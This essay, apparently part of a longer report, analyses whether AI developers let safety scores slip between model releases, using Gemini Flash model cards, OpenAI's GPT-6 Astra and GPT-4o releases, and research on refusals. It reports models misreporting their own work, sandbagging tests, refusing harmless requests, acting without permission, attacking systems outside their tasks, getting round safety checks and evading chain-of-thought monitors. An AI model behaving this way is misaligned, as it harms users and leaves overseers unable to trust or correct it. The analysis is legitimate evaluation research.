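Drug trials offer some support for this view. Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues (2010), in *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials*, combined 175 comparisons from 170 published trials and found almost no average difference between new and standard treatments. Of the 130 new treatments declared non-inferior, 58% did slightly better than the standard. Journals may be less likely to publish bad results, but Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, also found a positive average effect in officially registered trials, which should be less prone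 to this bias. According to FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010), the US Government Accountability Office found no evidence of biocreep in its review of US drug approvals, but the review included only 18 drugs approved mainly on non-inferiority evidence and could easily have missed a slow decline.

The margins themselves give patients little protection. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, calculated how well the margins in 174 trials would screen out weaker treatments. If 69% of the treatments entering such trials were worse than the standard, on average 52% of those that passed would be worse. If only half were worse at the start, the figure would be 36%. Gladstone and Vach think the second assumption may be closer to reality, so patients seem to be protected mainly because companies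 bring reasonably good drugs to trial.

A floor can keep safety from slipping even if most candidates aren't improvements, though. Suppose the true changes between releases follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and the developer blocks every true drop of more than one point. If the average candidate is only as good as the last release, the candidates that pass will be about 0.3 points better on average, because the rule removes the worst ones. If the average candidate is half a point worse, scores will hold roughly steady. If it is any worse, scores will slip, and at a full point worse they will fall by about 0.2 points per release on average.

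This calculation assumes that the changes are random. But a developer that wants a cheaper model may compress it until it barely passes the floor, and do the same with the next release. Each release would then use up most of the margin, and the total loss would approach *n* × *d*. A developer trying to reduce refusals of harmless requests could cause a similar decline in refusals of harmful ones.

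I expect such declines to be rare for general capabilities, because developers compete to improve them. Accuracy on school mathematics rose in all five of the updates that Sheng and Lu compared. Competition does less to raise safety scores, because customers notice a failed coding task more readily than a small rise in harmful answers. On the tests of disallowed content, images and sensitive conversations described in the previous section, GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 Thinking on 13 of 16. One update doesn't establish a trend, but it casts doubt on the assumption that safety improves steadily. A developer can check for slippage in its own models by testing one old reference model alongside every candidate, which adds one more set of test runs per release.

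## What do AI developers do when a new model scores worse than the last?

Google's Flash models, the cheaper and faster part of the Gemini family, can be followed through six updates using their published model cards. Each card reports safety results as changes from the previous Flash model. The figures below come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

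An automated grader checks each model's replies against Google's content policies, which prohibit material such as hate speech, dangerous instructions and sexually explicit content. "Violations" in the table is the share of replies that broke those policies. Tone measures how objective a model sounds on sensitive topics. Unjustified refusals are refusals of borderline requests that the model could have answered safely. All the figures are in percentage points, and a higher figure is better only for tone.

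| New model | Text violations | Multilingual violations | Image violations | Tone | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash (June 2025) | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 | +12.7 | not reported |
| 3 Flash (December 2025) | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | +3.8 | −10.4 |
| 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | −3.31 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.47 | +0.84 |
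| 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| Sum | +1.12 | −1.48 | +10.6 | +21.82 | −7.41 |

Google warns in every card that it has revised its tests, so the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The sums are only illustrative, because a fall on one version of a test may not cancel out a rise on another.

The image column shows how re-anchoring can lock in a loss. Violations rose by 12.9 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell by only 2.3 with Gemini 3 Flash. The next four models showed no change, so each would pass a floor with no margin, even though the changes add up to a 10.6-point increase in violations since Gemini 2.0 Flash.

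Four changes of exactly zero are also a little suspicious. Two training runs of the same network usually differ on a few percent of items, so scores on a demanding test should change at least slightly. Most likely, almost no replies break the policies on the revised image test. In that case, the real gap from Gemini 2.0 Flash may be smaller than 10.6 points, but the test is too easy to show much about later models.

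In the multilingual column, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost nearly all of what Gemini 3.6 Flash had gained, but Google DeepMind described the two changes differently. It wrote that the new model "outperforms" the old one when violations fell by 5.45 points, and that safety had "regressed slightly" when they rose by 5.4 points.

Unjustified refusals rose four times in a row, by 0.8, 0.25, 0.84 and 1.1 points. Each rise would pass a floor with a two-point margin, but together they come to about three points, which a floor anchored to the best score so far would catch. The rises may be partly chance. If each change were equally likely to go either way, four rises in a row would happen one time in 16. The cards include neither the number of prompts nor error bars. Unjustified refusals fell by 10.4 points with Gemini 3 Flash, so the latest model probably still refuses fewer harmless requests than Gemini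 2.5 Flash did.

Google released all six models, but a floor with a two-point margin on every column, measured against the previous release, would have blocked three of them: Gemini 2.5 Flash for text and image violations, 3.6 for tone, and 3.8 for multilingual violations.

### How Google explains the losses

Google intended some of the change in Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had trained the model to follow instructions more closely and to answer requests that earlier models had wrongly refused. The score for following instructions safely rose by 33.5 points. A developer could reasonably accept some extra violations in exchange for these improvements.

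However, that tradeoff got worse during development. Google DeepMind also reports results for an April 2025 preview, measured against the same Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Change from Gemini 2.0 Flash (points) | April preview | General release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions safely | +30.1 | +33.5 | +3.4 |
| Text violations | +4.1 | +8.7 | +4.6 |
| Multilingual violations | −0.49 | +1.55 | +2.04 |
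| Image violations | +9.6 | +12.9 | +3.3 |

The preview already had most of the gain in following instructions, with about half the increase in text violations. A floor wouldn't have helped Google choose between the two versions, because both did worse on images by far more than any ordinary margin would allow.

In all six cards, Google says that staff reviewed the flagged replies by hand and found that the remaining losses were overwhelmingly either false positives, meaning that the grader had flagged an acceptable reply, or "not egregious". For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google adds that these losses were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly for creative work such as historical fiction. The later cards don't give this kind of detail.

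False positives can explain a high violation rate, but not necessarily a rise in it. Suppose the grader flags 10% of the old model's replies and 15.4% of the new one's, and four out of five flags are wrong for both models. The true violation rate has still risen by about half, from 2% to about 3.1%. To show that the rise isn't real, Google would also have to review the old model's flagged replies and find that a smaller share of them were false positives. None of the cards reports such a comparison.

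"Not egregious" is a better defence, because it concerns how much harm the replies would do. A fictional Nazi's speech in a historical novel is much less worrying than a plan for an attack, yet each counts as one violation. But if Google thinks most of these violations don't matter, it would be better to remove them from the test or report the serious ones separately than to explain them after the results come in.

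Google bases its release decisions on separate "assurance evaluations", described in the card for Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than on the automated tests in the table. People outside the model's development team run these evaluations and keep the prompts from the developers so that nobody can train the model to pass. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body, reviews the results and decides whether to release the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed "similar safety performance" to Gemini 2.0 Flash in these evaluations, despite the large rises on the automated tests. In the later cards, including the one for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google says specialist testers found similar or better safety than in the previous model.

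Hidden tests run by a separate team are better evidence than development tests, because nobody has tuned the model to the hidden ones. But Google publishes figures only for the development tests, so outsiders can see how large the apparent losses are and can't tell how strongly the hidden tests count against them. A "similar" score on those tests could differ by half a point or by five.

Child safety is the exception, because Google uses fixed limits instead of comparing each model with an earlier one. From Gemini 3 Flash onwards, every Flash model has had to meet "required launch thresholds" set by expert teams. Google reports that every model met them but doesn't say what the thresholds are.

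### Clearing a new model by comparison

Google also uses comparison to decide whether a model has dangerous abilities. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Testing for these levels takes a lot of expert time, and Google ran the full set of tests on only one of the six Flash models. It cleared the others based on tests of a different model.

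| New model | Model that Google tested | Reason for relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro Preview | the new model is less capable |
| 3 Flash | 3 Pro | the new model is less capable |
| 3.5 Flash | 3.1 Pro, with extra cyber tests on the new model | no material increase in the relevant abilities |
| 3.6 Flash | 3.1 Pro, with extra cyber tests on the new model | no material increase in the relevant abilities |
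| 3.7 Flash | 3.7 Flash itself | not needed |
| 3.8 Flash | 3.7 Flash | no material increase in the relevant abilities |

This is a non-regression rule for danger, under which the new model must be no more capable of serious harm than one that has already passed. The first two cases are easy to accept, because a weaker model of the same generation is unlikely to have a dangerous ability that the stronger one lacks. The next two are harder to accept. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49% on a test of long software projects, compared with 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 63.9% on a test of machine-learning engineering, compared with 42.6%. Google's framework covers machine-learning research, so the 21-point gain on the second test looks material.

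Google's judgement about the critical levels seems to have been right in this case. A month later, it tested the stronger Gemini 3.7 Flash and found that the model reached none of those levels. The model could complete individual coding tasks but couldn't link them into a whole research project without human help.

But Gemini 3.7 Flash did reach two "alert thresholds", which are lower levels set as early warnings. One was for cyberattacks and the other for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the weapons tests, some experts got accurate and usable information from the model for every step of both scenarios. Google DeepMind concluded that the model fell short of the critical level because its average results were modest and the experts had to steer it.

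Google then used this model as the baseline for assessing the next, Gemini 3.8 Flash. It published that model's card only 20 days later, according to the dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. More depends here on the argument that the new model has no material increase in dangerous abilities, because a small increase could be enough to cross the line. Google DeepMind says its assessments support the argument but doesn't give their results.

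A chain of such comparisons, like a chain of safety scores, can allow each model to be slightly more dangerous than the last. So far Google has kept its chains short. It compared both Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with each other, and then ran a new set of tests on 3.7, which leaves Gemini 3.8 Flash one comparison away from a fully tested model.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a clearer case of accepting a known loss. Astra scored at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on OpenAI's tests of harmful content, and it was much better at staying within the limits of its task. But it was harder to monitor, because its written reasoning, or chain of thought, revealed less about its misbehaviour and it was better at evading monitors when told to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published with the model,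 lists this loss among the seven most important things to know about the launch.

The next table compares the two models on tests of unwanted behaviour. The first five rows are OpenAI's own tests. The last two come from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Gray Swan, which tests their resistance to attack.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety check that had blocked a command | 5 | 0 |
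| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64 | 19 |
| Attacked a planted server while stuck on a hacking exercise | 55.4 | 0 |
| Caused an unintended outcome in a simulated workplace | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Did something seriously objectionable in a simulated coding session | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| Falsified data in a research task (Apollo Research) | 36 | 0.17 |
| Followed a hidden malicious instruction at least once in 15 attempts (Gray Swan) | 27.0 | 8.5 |

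OpenAI gave two reasons for releasing Astra despite the loss of monitorability. The first was these gains, which leave less misbehavior for monitors to catch. The second was increased monitoring. OpenAI already ran automated monitors on its staff's use of its models, and it extended them to all outside use in which Astra operates software tools, at "significant compute cost".

A non-regression floor on monitorability would have blocked the release, however well Astra did on other measures. OpenAI instead weighed the loss in monitorability against gains elsewhere, which is closer to a weighted sum, though it didn't publish any weights. That seems defensible if the model really does misbehave much less often, but the evidence for that is weaker when the model is harder to monitor.

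In simulated coding sessions, OpenAI had both Sol and Astra continue 54,218 tasks from its own staff's work, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. The difference is far too large to be chance. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the models' chains of thought, and Astra's reveal less. If the two models had misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have to be less than half as good at catching Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's. A drop that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one would still exaggerate the improvement.

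Astra also showed signs of knowing it was in a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. To check whether this explained the result, OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The check can't cover cases in which a model recognised the test without writing that down.

The total conceals one loss. Flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more frequent with Astra, although flags overall fell.

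### Tests made from the old model's failures

OpenAI's choice of prompts probably also makes Astra's lead over earlier models larger on some tests than it would be on ordinary prompts. For one jailbreak test, OpenAI used attacking models told to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and it notes that lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected. Another test uses conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. OpenAI built its main tests of harmful content around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well.

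As an extreme example, suppose two models each mishandle 10% of all prompts, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a developer builds a test entirely from prompts the old model got wrong, the old model scores 0% and the new one 90%, although neither is better. The test can't contain any negative flips, because the old model got every prompt wrong. A floor set at the old model's score would be worthless, since any new model would meet it.

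Real tests are less one-sided than this. OpenAI has drawn prompts from the failures of several models, and GPT-5.5 scored lower than its predecessor in six of nine categories on tests of the same kind. But a developer that keeps adding recent failures to its tests will tend to see each new model score better than the last. It can correct for this by including prompts chosen without regard to the old model's mistakes, such as a random sample of real conversations, and many prompts that the old model handled correctly.

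For jailbreaks, OpenAI also ran fresh attacks on each model, using automated attackers that adapted to the model's replies over several turns. Astra did better than earlier models, and OpenAI had trained it against quite different attackers. This result is stronger evidence than the results on the fixed set of jailbreaks. OpenAI also replays jailbreaks from earlier testing, which works like a floor on a short list of repaired failures.

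OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. If it has improved a model since launch, the new model is compared with a higher score than the one OpenAI originally approved. That makes sense for users, who would be switching from the improved version, but two system cards can then give different scores for what looks like the same model.

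### What outside testers found

Outside tests of Astra gave mixed results. Apollo Research tested whether models would falsify data while helping with research into the welfare of AI systems. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained that false data would harm the systems being studied, Astra never falsified data in 20,000 runs. But Apollo doesn't consider these low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Apollo had only three days for testing and Astra often wrote that it was being tested.

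The UK government's AI Security Institute got a less favourable result. Its staff gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. For example, it wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to win their developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs.

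OpenAI's card includes these figures but no matching ones for earlier models. The Institute published a comparison on 28 September. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, reports that Astra misbehaved more often in the Institute's simulations than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, and carried out unprompted cyberattacks at significantly higher rates.

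This is the reverse of OpenAI's result with the planted server, where Sol attacked in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Both tests put a model under pressure on a very hard hacking task and gave it a chance to attack something it shouldn't. OpenAI designed its test after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during exercises of this type in July 2026. It says it didn't train Astra on planted servers, but its training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned to avoid the forms of cheating that OpenAI had in mind without learning to respect limits in general.

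Another possibility is that Astra recognized that the Institute's simulation wasn't real. It often considered whether its surroundings were fake, and sometimes spotted inaccuracies in them. If it attacked only when it was sure that nobody could be hurt, the result would be less alarming. The Institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. It pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly dismissed parts of real systems as simulated and then attacked them.

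So whether Astra meets a floor on "attacks outside its task" depends on which of two reasonable tests the developer chooses. OpenAI could have set such a floor in good faith and met it easily. This is a good reason to let someone other than the developer choose at least some of the tests, and to run those tests on the old model too before the release decision.

Tests of dangerous abilities can disagree in the same way. The commentator Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, fell slightly on one group of OpenAI's biology tests, while a firm called Sequitur Research found large improvements. A lower score on such a test would normally be reassuring, but Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and did less well than it could, which would make the lower score a reason for more concern.

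### A model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, the same day the Institute published its comparison, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the launch had been due within days or weeks. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

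Jain described a trade-off between these failures and "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Persistence and these failures are probably hard to separate, because a model that keeps looking for another way to finish a job will sometimes find one it shouldn't use. OpenAI decided that the reduction in laziness didn't make up for the failures.

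It isn't clear whether OpenAI was applying a non-regression floor or a fixed limit. Jain compared the model with its predecessor, but also said in a statement that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). If GPT-6 Astra had only just met that bar, a noticeably worse model would have failed both kinds of rule. OpenAI published no scores with the announcement.

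The decision shows that a regression can stop a release even when there is a commercial cost. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched new products. But the announcement followed a summer of security incidents involving AI agents, when OpenAI was under unusual public pressure. One decision made at such a time is weak evidence of what the company would do under less pressure.

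OpenAI didn't treat every regression this way. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared seven weeks later, on 17 November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a second model, GPT-6.2 Sol. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The new fault may be smaller, or OpenAI may consider an omission less serious than a false statement.

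Resistance to jailbreaks also fell in both models, and OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the models would refuse. According to Mowshowitz, this made up for only part of the loss. Such a repair can be quicker than training a new model, and it deals with the danger most directly. But it will probably also make the model refuse more legitimate requests on the same subjects, so a developer should rerun the tests for unjustified refusals.

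Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was also useful because it led OpenAI to compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the last model in the line that it had released. If OpenAI had released 6.1 and used it as the baseline, 6.2's reports on its work might have looked no worse, or even better.

### Reporting a comparison and being bound by it

Both companies now tell the public when a new model does worse than the last, sometimes in plain terms. This helps customers prepare for the decline and helps outside researchers know where to look. But a published comparison becomes a release condition only if the developer decides in advance which declines would stop a release, and then stops the release if one occurs.

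Google's model cards for Flash state one condition of this kind, the child-safety thresholds, and it doesn't depend on the previous model. For everything else, the cards report the change from the last model and include an explanation if the result is worse. Neither a rise of 12.9 points in image violations nor one of 5.4 points in other languages stopped a release. Google may have internal limits that these results didn't breach, but the cards don't state how large a loss would have to be to stop a release.

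OpenAI has more formal checkpoints. Since the summer of 2026, Astra models have had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's own staff can use them widely. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes safety reviews between the stages of research, internal use and public release, and "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Each stage requires that all the protections together be sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. This standard is absolute and doesn't depend on how the previous model performed.

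OpenAI has come closest to a binding promise about regressions in monitoring. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it writes that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI didn't explain how it would define the limit.

Read literally, the promise is a floor, with GPT-6 Astra as the anchor and the limit as the margin. But OpenAI gave no measure or number, so nobody outside the company can check whether it keeps the promise. The first occasion to check came eleven weeks later, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its chain of thought in some tests. OpenAI released the model. Perhaps the further loss was within the limit, or perhaps OpenAI thought it had met the exception. If OpenAI had published the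 limit in September, outsiders could have compared the loss with it.

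## When does the rule preserve the previous model's mistakes?

A developer can meet every floor it sets and keep releasing models with the same fault. This happens when the old model scored badly, when the test counts the fault as a success, or when correcting the fault would lower another protected score.

### A low score as the standard

In August 2025 users complained that OpenAI's new GPT-5 was too formal, and on 15 August the company released a warmer version. The technology site Dataconomy (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy" compared with the previous GPT-5 personality. By that result, the update would have met a non-regression floor for sycophancy.

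OpenAI later built two tests that it didn't have in August, one for conversations with users who may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania, and one for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the 15 August version followed the company's policies in 27.3% of its replies on mental health and 50.7% on emotional reliance. An update released on 3 October scored 92.6% and 97.6%.

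If OpenAI had set floors at the August scores with a two-point margin, a candidate that mishandled almost three-quarters of the mental-health conversations would have passed.

The tests probably make the August version look worse than it was in ordinary use, because OpenAI built them around cases its existing models handled badly. But OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the October update also cut faulty replies in real use, by 65% for mental health and about 80% for emotional reliance.

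A relative floor avoids the need to agree on an adequate score. That would have been difficult here, since the clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. But people who disagree about whether a model needs 90% or 97% can still agree that 27% is too low.

The next release, GPT-5.1 Instant, would have passed or failed depending on the anchor. OpenAI tested all three versions together.

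| Test | August version (%) | October version (%) | GPT-5.1 Instant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 25.1 | 94.4 | 88.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8 | 98.6 | 94.5 |

GPT-5.1 Instant easily clears both floors when August is the anchor, but fails both when the anchor is October with a two-point margin. OpenAI called the mental-health result a "slight regression" and noted that the model still outperformed the August version. But since October, the share of bad replies had roughly doubled on mental health, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and almost quadrupled on emotional reliance. OpenAI may have thought these regressions were worth accepting for the gains of about nine points each on harassment and hate.

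The August version's score on emotional reliance also rose from 50.7% to 68.8% between the two documents. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve, so the test probably changed rather than the model. A developer that kept using 50.7% as its anchor would have set its floor 18 points too low.

### When the test counts a fault as a success

Some safety tests count every refusal as a success. Suppose one of these tests has 600 prompts that ask for something harmful and 400 that only sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

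| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (of 600) | 590 | 588 |
| Harmless requests refused (of 400) | 310 | 62 |
| All requests refused (of 1,000) | 900 | 650 |

The new model answers two more harmful requests and 248 more harmless ones. If the developer scores models by total refusals, the score falls from 90% to 65%, and any ordinary floor blocks the new model even though it is much better.

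The usual remedy is to measure both the share of harmful requests that the model answers and the share of harmless requests that it refuses. In this example, harmful answers rise from 1.7% to 2.0% and unjustified refusals fall from 77.5% to 15.5%, so the new model passes both floors if each allows a measure to worsen by one point. Measuring both also stops a developer from passing the test with a model that refuses everything.

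*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both rates for 21 models with publicly downloadable weights and found almost no correlation between them (−0.03), so a model that refuses a lot isn't necessarily hard to misuse. The table gives five of the paper's results on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that includes many harmless requests that look unsafe.

| Model | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
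|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Falcon3 7B | 9.47 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |

In one absurd case, Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, because the reply might seem discriminatory. A test that counted refusals of prompts about religion as protection against hate speech would have scored this refusal as a success.

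A developer that tracks only harmful answers can let unjustified refusals grow. Between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, unjustified refusals rose from 6.6% to 8.6% on a test focused on hate speech, while harmful answers stayed below 0.12%. These models would have passed a floor on harmful answers alone with almost any margin.

Paired measures work less well when the same words can come from people with very different intentions. A question about the lethal dose of a medicine might come from a nurse or from someone planning suicide. If the prompt gives no further clue, making the model more cautious reduces the risk that it helps someone to die but also makes it refuse more nurses.

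Training methods often face this conflict. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares several on 500 harmless questions and a set of harmful ones. SafeChain reduced unjustified refusals but gave limited protection against harmful requests. R2D blocked far more harmful requests but often refused many more harmless ones.

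Released models have the same problem. Google accepted more policy violations in Gemini 2.5 Flash partly to reduce unjustified refusals. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it said the previous model had often refused questions that broke no rules, according to VentureBeat. The new model refused less, but it scored worse on sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI said that trials with real users had shown no increase in bad replies about self-harm, and that separate safeguards in ChatGPT would limit sexual content. OpenAI would have learned from floors on both measures that it had a conflict to resolve, but not how to resolve it.

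The two measures aren't equally reliable either. Al Hasan and Biswas used two grader models, whose results largely matched on unjustified refusals but differed substantially on harmful answers. Changing the grader could therefore change whether a candidate passes the floor on harmful answers.

### Stuck on the trade-off curve

Suppose a developer can make its model more or less cautious, but with current training methods it can't do better than

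harmless requests refused (%) × harmful requests answered (%) = 16

It can then choose any version on this curve, including the following five.

| Version | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 16 |
| B | 2 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 2 |
| E | 16 | 1 |

The developer has released version A. Most people would probably prefer C, which refuses three more harmless requests in every hundred but answers twelve fewer harmful ones. If each measure has a floor with no margin, C can't replace A because it refuses more harmless requests. The floors block B, D and E for the same reason.

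A developer that started with E couldn't move to C either, because C answers more harmful requests. Two companies with the same technology and the same release rule would stay at opposite ends of the curve only because their first models were there. Economists call such a curve a Pareto frontier, which means that nobody on it can improve one measure without making the other worse.

A margin of one point lets the developer replace A with B. If the developer then re-anchors to B, the next release can refuse 3% of harmless requests and answer 5.3% of harmful ones, and the release after that can be C. So re-anchoring allows cumulative slippage, but it also lets a developer reach a better balance in small steps. Anchoring to the best score so far prevents both. Version A's 1% remains the best score on harmless requests, so no later model may refuse more than 2% of them, and the developer is stuck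 at B.

This argument applies mainly when the developer is only adjusting how cautious a model is. Better training can move the whole curve. If the two rates multiplied to 4 instead of 16, a new model could refuse 1% of harmless requests and answer 4% of harmful ones, which would pass both floors against A. The floors would still rule out a model with 2% on each measure, which many people would prefer, but the developer could replace A with a better model.

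Real models may often have room to reduce both unjustified refusals and harmful answers. In Al Hasan and Biswas's results, Qwen2.5 7B did better than Llama 3 8B on both. Moving from DeepSeek-R1 7B to a model that behaved like Qwen2.5 7B would raise unjustified refusals by 0.54 points and cut harmful answers by 29.55 points. Hardly anyone would oppose that change, but floors with no margin would forbid it. A one-point margin would allow it.

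The problem gets worse as the developer protects more measures, because a good change is more likely to worsen at least one of them. OpenAI's addendum lists 25 scores for the August and October versions of GPT-5. The October version did better on 19, the same on one and worse on five. Three of the five declines were smaller than a point. The other two were on a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, where accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%. A floor with a two-point margin on every score would have blocked this update, which raised the mental-health score by 65 points.

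OpenAI could have avoided that by leaving factual questions off its list of protected measures. But two measures of safety can also conflict. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5-mini through 14 scripted conversations with distressed or lonely users, five times each, and an automated judge scored every reply from 1 to 10. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis, averaging 9.20 to GPT-4o's 8.41, but worse at avoiding harmful advice and advice best left to professionals, averaging 9.28 to GPT-4o's 9.70.

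Floors with a margin of 0.4 points would have blocked GPT-5-mini from replacing GPT-4o, while a weighted sum would have allowed it. Keeman and Keeman weighted crisis detection at 30% and safe advice at 20%, and the overall score rose slightly, from 9.07 to 9.20, though the three models they tested didn't differ significantly in overall score. It isn't obvious which rule is better. In the conversation about panic attacks, the score for safe advice fell by two points, which could matter a great deal to someone having a panic attack. A developer has to decide how much a missed crisis matters compared with bad advice, and the floors would block the new model without anyone deciding this.

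### GPT-4o

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model during training for replies like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. But that work wasn't yet part of release testing, and OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval than to its expert testers' doubts.

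A floor on user approval would have made it harder to correct the mistake. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (*The New York Times*, 2025). They report that users in the trial preferred the sycophantic version's replies and were more likely to come back to it every day. If OpenAI had set a floor on either measure and then raised it to that version's score, a less flattering successor might well have failed. GPT-5, which flattered users less, disappointed some of them. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily use by 5%.

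The previous release was a very useful fallback. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April as a stopgap. Switching fully back to the earlier version then took about 24 hours, while training a corrected model would very likely have taken much longer. That June, OpenAI also went back to an earlier version of o4-mini. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it withdrew the newer version less than a week after release because automated monitors were flagging more of its content.

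But the earlier version of GPT-4o was also somewhat sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a release from late March, one of the versions its chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If OpenAI had then written a sycophancy test and set the floor at the March release's score, the test would probably have caught a repeat of the April update, but it would also have allowed the March level of sycophancy in every later model.

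After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, block a launch even when the only evidence was staff judgement. This is a sensible addition to any set of floors because testers can object to behaviour that nobody can yet measure.

GPT-4o remained the default model until August. On 4 August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) acknowledged that the model had in rare cases failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Three days later, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from most accounts, with no notice period, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) pointed out. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

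The protesters' attachment to GPT-4o wasn't evidence that it was safe, though they had good reasons to want it back. In Keeman and Keeman's conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. Clinicians working with OpenAI found that the October version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance.

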